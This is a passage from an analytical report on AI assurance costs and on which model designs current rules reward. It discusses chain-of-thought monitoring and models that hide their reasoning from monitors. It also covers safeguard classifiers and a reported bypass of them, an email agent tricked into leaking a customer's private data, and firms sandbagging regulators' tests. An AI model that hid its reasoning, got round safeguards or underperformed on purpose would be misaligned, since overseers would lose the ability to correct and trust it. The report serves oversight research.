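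Sparse circuits could also let developers trace a requirement to the weights that implement it, the step that blocks ordinary networks at DAL C. But when Gao and colleagues analysed circuits by hand for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, each circuit took a researcher about a day. At that rate, a million behaviours would take about 4,000 person-years. Some neurons also had other meanings outside the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have explanations of their own, unlike those in ordinary models. That could help automate the review, though reviewers would still have to work out what the weights do together.

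The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable ability. AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a block save little work. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and every answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but conclude that training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020.

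### Models with named concepts

A much cheaper approach makes only the last step readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, a company with a commercial interest in interpretable models. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. Just before the output, an extra module turns the model's internal state into a sum, which gives each possible next token a score:

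score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A reviewer can see how much each concept contributed, as in the additive models for credit scoring. Together, the named and unnamed concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. The model learned the unnamed concepts in training without labels, so people can read less than 88% of what determines the output.

The overhead looks modest. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters and, with the same library, would account for less than 1% of a frontier model's. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differed in training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

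Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and they report a small penalty that stays constant as models grow. The smallest models are a poor guide, because at 10 million parameters the module makes up 89% of the network. The evidence also doesn't extend to frontier scale. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, while outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, more than 250 times as many. A more capable model might also need a larger library.

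The lower price comes with less evidence. A reviewer can see whether the concept "legal threats" contributed to an answer, but the layers that activated it are as hard to interpret as any other transformer's. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, also objects that training a model to match labelled concepts may make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. Removing a concept from the sum changes the score by a known amount, which partly addresses this objection. But a concept may carry information that its label doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues call this leakage and designed their training to reduce it.

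Other designs have less evidence behind them. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that restricts a model's internal states to a fixed codebook. Researchers had tested this design only on relatively small models and a few tasks.

### Can a monitor read the model's reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their working, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second model can serve as a runtime checker that sees both this reasoning and the model's actions. It can raise an alarm when, for example, an agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

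In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warned that it may be fragile. The paper's many authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They accepted that monitors miss some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring.

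How much of a model's reasoning can be monitored depends on its architecture. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that standard transformers cannot reason through a long series of steps without writing some of them down. A model with 100 layers, for example, has to write text partway through any chain of more than about 100 steps, and a monitor can read that text.

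This limit could make a safety case much cheaper. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines one in which developers would show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect dangerous reasoning in the text. They would not have to explain the model's weights, but they would have to show that the monitor, usually another language model, doesn't share the first model's blind spots.

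Monitoring works fairly well on recent models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of ordinary behaviour it lets pass. A monitor that catches 90% and lets 95% pass scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero.

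That paper also reports that a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total.

Developers may give up more by rejecting architectures that reason in hidden vectors, or *latent* states, because a few lists of numbers can replace many written words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes latent reasoning as trading a readable chain for efficiency. Hidden reasoning can sometimes still be monitored. The paper cites work by Ramjee, who detected misaligned reasoning in a latent-reasoning model's hidden states even when its output looked fine. But that model had a planted fault, which is easier to look for than an unknown one.

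### Is readable reasoning already disappearing?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper, warned against a race into "unmonitorability" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

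Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its data through the same layers several times before writing each token. If the 100-layer model looped four times, it could take about 400 steps in a row without writing anything.

Ordinary progress weakens monitoring too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Some architectural changes also increase this ability. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its measures are indirect, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*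 (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If this continues, a developer that wants to preserve readable reasoning may have to hold back general improvements as well as unusual architectures.

OpenAI remains committed to not directly training the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning during training might learn to hide that reasoning and misbehave anyway. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to shape their written reasoning when asked to. The company promised to report this ability in system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards.

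Even a sincere commitment can fail by accident. OpenAI later found that it had graded some models' chains of thought during training, but concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect on monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives the reviewer's estimate that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

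The Frontier Model Forum advises preferring architectures that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give similar insight. That condition rarely holds when a looped or latent model performs better. The post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is reasoning in hidden vectors) discusses whether developers should commit to an architecture or to a level of monitorability. A comment on the post favours committing to an architecture, because it is hard to win an argument about ambiguous test results once a company has trained an expensive model.

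A rule about architecture would also be cheaper to check, though it could forbid a hidden-reasoning model that turned out to be easy to monitor. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Outsiders depend on developers for such information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes four indicators and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left at least one undisclosed.

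Training may recover some readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tried this on three models that earlier training had made less monitorable, for example by shortening their reasoning. Monitoring improved in all three. None had an architecture that let it reason further without writing, so the method may help less with a looped model.

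### Would narrow services be easier to assure?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had relied too much on the picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a collection of systems that each do a limited job. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and others develop new services. Together, they could be as capable as a general AI, even though none had a broad goal of its own.

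A component with a limited job is easier to assure. A translation service takes in text and returns text, so it has a reasonably clear specification and needs no access to bank accounts. If its interface is fixed, developers can also replace it without repeating all the assurance work on other components, such as one that designs circuits. Aircraft makers partition their computers to get the same saving.

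Critics doubted that narrow services would remove the main dangers. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought services could be safer and easier to control, but worried that malicious people would misuse them. *Drexler on AI Risk* singles out military AI, where competition strongly pushes countries to move quickly and goals are harder to specify than in finance. Customers also want finished results, so a firm that has to combine 20 services to organise a conference will want a planner that coordinates the work and corrects mistakes, which is an agent with a broad goal.

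The loss in performance depends on the job and on how much information the services pass to each other. Errors also build up along the chain. If each of ten services gets its part right 99% of the time, about one job in ten will contain an error.

AI companies have so far taken only part of Drexler's route. They sell many specialised products, but often run them on one general model with different instructions and tools. Because these products share the same weights, they may make the same mistakes, as with the programs that AI agents wrote for Ron and colleagues. An agent that reviews another's work may therefore approve its errors.

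Some frontier models have separate parts, but those parts do not help much with assurance. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the network is idle for any given token. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two at a time.

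Developers do not assign subjects such as chemistry or law to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and Mistral found no obvious pattern in which of Mixtral's experts handled which topics. Each expert receives and returns lists of numbers that people cannot read, so testers cannot say what its correct output would be. Mixtral's router can choose from 28 pairs of experts in each of 32 layers, which gives a token 28³² possible routes through the network, a 47-digit number. Retraining can also change the router and all the experts together. Gao and colleagues class such models as dense because almost all their weights are non-zero, though they think that combining experts with sparse weights could help interpretability.

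Agents with well-defined jobs can pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose a company uses one agent to read private customer files and write summaries for staff, and this agent cannot contact anyone outside the company. A second agent uses the summaries to answer customers' emails, but it cannot open the files. Each passes its own tests. A stranger then emails the second agent, gives a customer's name, and writes, "Please include all the background notes on my account." The second agent sends the summary, which gives the stranger the customer's private information.

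Neither agent broke its own rules. The system as a whole lacked a rule that private information must not reach anyone whose identity the company has not checked. A simple checker on outgoing mail could enforce part of that rule, but only if someone had first analysed how the agents work together.

### What if AI only writes the software?

A developer can also keep the learned model out of the product. An AI writes a conventional program and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A small proof checker rejects any wrong proof, however the AI produced it, so the developer needs little evidence about the AI's weights. Retraining the AI doesn't affect programs that have already passed the check. Reliable Robotics similarly uses machine learning on the ground but not in the aircraft.

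*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a broader family of proposals, which also covers AI systems that act in the world. Each proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

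For a controller that adds chlorine to a town's water, the specification might require the concentration at every tap to stay below a limit. The world model would describe the pipes and the possible rates of flow, and the verifier would prove that no command the controller can give would push the concentration above the limit. Where the flow is uncertain, the world model should use the worst case, which here is the lowest plausible flow. But too little chlorine is also dangerous, so the specification needs a lower limit, for which the worst case is the highest plausible flow. If the range of possible flows is too wide, no dose will satisfy both limits.

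The seL4 team estimated that a second formally verified kernel would cost $127 a line, or $1.27 million for 10,000 lines. That estimate assumed that people would write the proofs, but AI models have since become good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Suppose $1 million went on code and proofs, and the rest on writing and reviewing the specification. If AI cut the cost of code and proofs by 90%, the total would fall to $370,000, and nearly three-quarters of it would go on the specification.

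Cheaper proofs make gaps in the specification more important. Suppose the specification for a file-compression program says only that unpacking a file must restore the original exactly. The program could also send a copy of the file to a stranger and still meet the specification. Few human programmers would add such a function, but an AI with bad goals, or one manipulated by an attacker, might. The developer could prevent this leak by running the program without network access, but other gaps may have no such simple remedy.

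World models present a similar difficulty. A proof about a compression program needs little more than a description of the computer, but a proof that a research assistant will never help someone build a weapon would need a model of chemistry, biology and what people do with information. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use. That is a good answer for a specification about chlorine, but it is less convincing for an assistant that will discuss any subject.

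The loss in performance therefore depends on the task. A proved program may do everything the customer wants from an operating system or a pump controller, but nobody knows how to write a conventional program that comes close to a frontier model at open-ended conversation. The developer would also still have a frontier model internally, and would need evidence that people cannot steal or misuse it and that it will not cause harm while writing software.

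### Could researchers analyse ordinary models instead?

None of these redesigns would be necessary if researchers could learn enough by examining ordinary models after training. Developers would keep the models' full performance and pay only for the analysis. This is probably the strongest economic argument against interpretable designs, since even analysis that cost $50 million per model would be cheaper than a redesign that made a $100 million training bill 100 times larger.

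Current methods fall well short of fully explaining how models work. Reviewing earlier work, Gao and colleagues describe one method that needed thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Another worked on commercial models but could not fully explain how they direct attention from one word to another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in December 2025 that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to more practical goals.

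Madsen and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A probe may show that a model's internal state contains information, such as whether a statement is false, without showing that the model uses it. Their company sells the alternative, but a safety case that relied on the probe would still need to show that the model uses the information. It would also need new evidence after each retraining, because a probe fitted to the old weights may not work on the new ones.

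The Frontier Model Forum wrote in January 2026 that interpretability methods could eventually replace or even outperform the monitoring of written reasoning, but advised developers to keep reasoning readable until then. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan if written reasoning stops being informative, though it says the company is increasing its investment in other methods. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken across audits, monitoring and post-incident investigations.

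A narrower analysis may be enough for some claims. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the translated change made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type. They suggest applying this method to a small but important set of behaviours, such as deception. That would cost far less than a sparse frontier model and could provide evidence for a safety case, but their results so far come from small models and simple tasks.

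Even a complete explanation of a model would not show that it is safe. A reviewer could follow every step that leads an agent to delete a folder and still not know whether the deletion is safe, because that depends on whether anyone still needs the files, and the answer may not be anywhere in the model. Boeing's engineers could read every line of the original MCAS software, but its requirements were still unsafe. A developer with a fully readable model would still have to decide what the model must never do, analyse the systems it connects to and test it with real users. A readable design could therefore save only part of today's assurance cost.

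## Which designs do current frontier AI rules reward?

A readable model lowers its developer's assurance cost only if someone accepts readability as evidence. Current laws and company policies mostly require tests of what a model can do, documents about how the company manages risk, and safeguards around the model. A developer that made its network modular or interpretable would still have to produce nearly all of this. Readable reasoning is a partial exception, because outside assessors have begun to examine it.

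| Regime | Main evidence | Would a modular or interpretable model cost less to bring into compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation, risk evaluations, safeguards, security, incident reports | Slightly, if its risks were easier to analyse |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | Hardly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Hardly |
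| Developers' own frameworks | Capability tests, safeguards, monitoring, risk reports | Not for misuse, perhaps for loss of control |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Access to models, training records and written reasoning | Perhaps, but there is no pass mark |

### What do the laws require?

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to write technical documentation, inform firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

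The documentation has to cover the architecture and explain the main design choices. A developer can meet this requirement by describing an ordinary transformer, without showing that anyone can follow how it reaches an answer. An unusual modular design might even take longer to document.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter concentrates on the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The safeguards it gives as examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, releasing the model in stages and, among emerging methods, making the model's chain of thought transparent. A developer can therefore cite readable reasoning as a safeguard, but can also cite a filter, which can be added without retraining the model.

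The Code also lets developers do less evaluation if a new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. One condition is that the two models have no known differences, including in architecture, that could foreseeably raise the risk. This gives developers a reason to keep a familiar architecture. Aircraft makers have a similar reason to amend an old certificate, because it saves them money.

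California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. Developers choose their own methods, so using an interpretable network would not reduce what they must publish.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A model with readable reasoning could help its developer quickly work out what went wrong, although ordinary logs of the model's actions might be enough.

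A hypothetical example shows how weak these incentives are. Suppose compliance costs $10 million per model, including $2 million for evidence that the model does not pursue harmful aims of its own. An interpretable design that halved the cost of this evidence would save $1 million, so it would pay for itself only if it added less than 1% to a $100 million training bill. Weight-sparse networks would exceed that limit because they need at least 100 times as much computing, but a small readable module like the one in Steerling-8B might not.

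### What do developers require of themselves?

Several frontier developers' own safety frameworks usually tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer must add stronger protection before releasing it. The model poses the same danger whether its network is dense, sparse or divided into modules, so the developer can't avoid the requirement by choosing a more readable design.

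OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out measures for each stage of a model's life. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them. Alignment testing concerns the model's own behaviour, but most of the other measures apply to the systems around the model.

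Anthropic publishes similar evidence. Its report on its newest models covers biological threats, cyber capabilities, safeguards and agent safety, among other subjects, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also writes Risk Reports, which argue that its models' remaining risks are low enough. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of one report about AI automating research and expected Anthropic to revise the text. Such a review can improve the safety argument without any change to the model.

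Readable designs could reduce the cost of evidence about loss of control more than the cost of evidence about misuse. A developer can test fairly directly whether a model gives weapons advice. Tests for loss of control are less reliable because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Evidence about how the model reached its decisions would then be more useful than many more tests.

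### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that send requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has some of these safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 is a form of the simplex architecture, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

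Anthropic tuned the safeguards cautiously so that it could release Fable quickly. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests.

The US government then imposed export controls on the models because of a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards. Fable returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking group found that the model's weights had not changed. Speed alone could explain why Anthropic responded to government pressure by improving the classifier, since training a new architecture would have taken far longer.

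The safeguards lowered performance somewhat. Anthropic tested the next versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of about three tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened. The standard error was about two points for each model, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller. Fable 5.1 still did far better than Fable 5, which scored 42.0%.

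Anthropic can also improve the safeguards separately from the model. It reports that the version 5.1 cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests and that the biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless questions. Current rules therefore reward a kind of modularity in which the model, the checker and the fallback are separate, but the network inside the model doesn't have to change.

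This arrangement still needs evidence about the whole system, because tests of the main model can't reveal problems that the fallback models introduce. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

Anthropic kept the same approach in November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two again share one underlying model, and that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting customers narrows the operating domain by limiting who can use the model instead of where it runs. It also spares Anthropic the cost of training and evaluating a second model for specialists.

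### How much do safeguard classifiers cost?

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests now need much less computing than they used to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. That version also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic said this increase was not statistically significant.

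Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version adds about 1% to computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. For a developer spending $1 billion a year on running a model, the classifiers would cost about $10 million, down from $237 million for the earlier version. The 1% figure comes from a system guarding Claude Opus 4, and the percentage would be higher for a model that was cheaper to run.

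The fall in refusals is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic measured the two published rates differently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems on the same measures:

| System | Computing, relative to the earlier system | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
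| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system, with an internal probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

On this measure, refusals fell by about a third, not the 87% in Anthropic's announcement. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Its lower rate of weaknesses is uncertain, because testers found only one in about 198,000 attempts. If the true rate were 0.019 per 1,000 attempts, testers would still find at most one weakness in that many attempts about 11% of the time by chance.

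Most of the reduction in computing came from checking traffic in two stages and using newer, more efficient classifiers, which together cut it to 27.8% of the earlier system's. Using a simple probe as the first check cut it by a further factor of eight. The probe checks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while writing an answer, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. In an example using open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

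Anthropic says the probe builds on its interpretability research, so that research lowered an assurance cost on an ordinary network. A network that is easier to interpret might make the probe more accurate, but a redesign could save at most the roughly 1% that running the classifiers adds to the computing bill.

### What do embedded evaluators examine?

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for dangers that arise during development. It also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

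In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR aimed to assess the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

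| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training |

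Apollo's assessment comes closest to rewarding a particular architecture. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of the assessment's four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion could be detected. That should be easier to show for a model that has to write out long chains of reasoning than for one that can reason in hidden vectors. A developer of a hidden-reasoning model would need other evidence, such as reliable internal probes.

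Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. If customers or regulators came to expect such claims, developers would have a reason to choose designs that made the claims cheap to verify. For now, embedded evaluation programmes are voluntary, and evaluators publish findings instead of issuing certificates.

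Goodfire's work could also influence design, but it supports the alternative of analysing ordinary models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. If they learned that one kind of network was easier to debug, they might adopt it, though faster engineering would be as good a reason to do so as cheaper assurance.

The pilots are too small for a redesign to save OpenAI much. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which OpenAI provides computing and workspace but pays no fee.

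The assessors' access is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

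Confidentiality may further weaken the incentive to change a network. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers move faster. Details of a new architecture could easily be redacted for the same reason. If a company built a network that was easier to check, evaluators could then still publish their conclusions but might be unable to explain publicly why the network was better.

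### How could compute thresholds affect design?

Some legal duties depend on how much computing went into training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size might use only 40 billion parameters for each token. Training it on the same data would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. Its developer would avoid the presumption of systemic risk, even though the model is no easier to assure than the dense one.

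The threshold can also penalise interpretable designs. Suppose an ordinary model takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A weight-sparse model of similar ability would be easier to understand, but training it would take at least 100 times as many operations, or 2 × 10²⁶. That exceeds both the EU's and California's thresholds, so the developer would take on more legal duties.

In other cases, a threshold might unintentionally favour monitoring. A small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor. The laws count the computing used in training, not in answering questions, so the smaller model is more likely to stay below the threshold.

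*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes several ways firms might exploit the EU's threshold. They could build small but capable models, or use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. They could also spread training across many devices, which makes the total compute hard to measure, or tune a model to do badly on the tests regulators use to judge its capabilities.

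Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The EU AI Act's introductory text counts computing used to generate synthetic training data toward the systemic-risk threshold, which could include some of the work involved in distillation. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below that threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

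Rules can also encourage modularity that does nothing for safety. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might wrap an AI model in simple rule-based software and argue that the result falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The product would have separate parts, but the model would be just as risky. Similarly, Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which put it under less demanding environmental rules.

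These strategies are hypotheses. In mid-2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms using them in response to the EU Act, which was still new. Small and distilled models are also cheaper to run, so a developer might choose them even if there were no threshold. It would be better evidence if new models clustered just below 10²⁵ operations, with few just above, and had not done so before the rule.

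The most capable models are unlikely to cluster just below the EU threshold, because their developers would have to give up too much capability to stay there. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about twice the threshold in 2023. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance. That is well under 1% of a $100 million training bill, so the threshold probably matters more to developers whose models are already near it.

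### Has a developer changed a model's architecture for assurance?

No developer in the cases above changed a frontier model's architecture to make it easier to assure. Anthropic added classifiers and a fallback. OpenAI committed not to train chains of thought directly, which limits how it trains its models but not how it builds the network. Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B to be interpretable, but that model is far from the frontier.

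OpenAI may have moved in the opposite direction with GPT-6 Astra, if the press report that it is a looped transformer is correct.

A developer could have rejected an architecture because it would be too hard to monitor. Outsiders would probably not know, because companies keep many design decisions secret. Embedded evaluators could look for such decisions in design records, if companies gave them access and let them publish their findings.

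### Could the bills in Congress change the incentives?

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government more power over frontier models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

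Requiring approval could make design matter much more, because developers would lose revenue while they waited. If a model would earn $500 million a month, an interpretable design that shortened the review by two months would be worth $1 billion to the developer, far more than the $1 million saving in the earlier example. But the design would shorten the review only if the regulator accepted evidence about the model's internal workings. If the regulator relied on capability tests alone, every design would face much the same delay, and developers would have no new reason to prefer an interpretable one.

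Under liability, by contrast, a developer would save money by preventing harm, whatever method it used. A readable network might help the developer find a dangerous fault before release, but a classifier that blocked the harmful action resulting from that fault would save just as much in damages and would probably cost less.

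## Do assurance costs protect incumbents, and can rules be written to avoid it?

If Congress required approval before a frontier model's release, assurance costs could rise far above today's level, but the leading developers might still benefit overall. Assurance costs can protect established firms, because a large firm can spread a fixed cost over more sales. They can also protect established designs, because updating an approved design usually costs much less than getting a new one approved. A rule that weakens one of these effects can strengthen the other.

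### How does a cost protect a firm or a design?

Suppose approval costs every applicant $50 million. That is 0.5% of a year's revenue for a firm earning $10 billion and 50% for a firm earning $100 million. If both make a 20% profit before this cost, the large firm still makes $1.95 billion, but the small firm's $20 million profit becomes a $30 million loss. The small firm may therefore stay out of the market even if its product is better.

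The fixed part of the cost protects large firms. A cost proportional to revenue would not have this effect. At 0.5% of revenue, the small firm would pay only $500,000.

Now suppose a firm already has an approved design and can update it for $5 million. A new design would cost $50 million to approve, so the firm will choose it only if it is worth at least $45 million more than the updated one. This would be true even if the firm had no competitors. Boeing faced this kind of choice when it extended the 737, although approval was only one of the costs.

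An entrant has no approved design to update. If it would pay $50 million for either design, it will choose the new one even if that is only slightly better. Keeping entrants out can therefore help old designs survive, because entrants have the least reason to prefer them. But entrants will also lean towards a familiar design if regulators already know how to assess it:

| Who is choosing | Approval cost, familiar design | Approval cost, new design | Extra value the new design needs |
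|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with an approved design | $5 million | $50 million | $45 million |
| Entrant, when regulators know neither design | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| Entrant, when regulators know the familiar design | $30 million | $50 million | $20 million |

The first firm to use a new design may have to work out an assurance method with the regulator, as Daedalean did for its neural networks. Later applicants can often use that method without paying for it, so each firm has a reason to wait for another to go first.

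### What happened in medical devices?

Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014) examined American medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007 and found that the first device in a new category spent 34% longer in the approval process than the second. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second. The published version (2017) estimates that the cost of such a delay is at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

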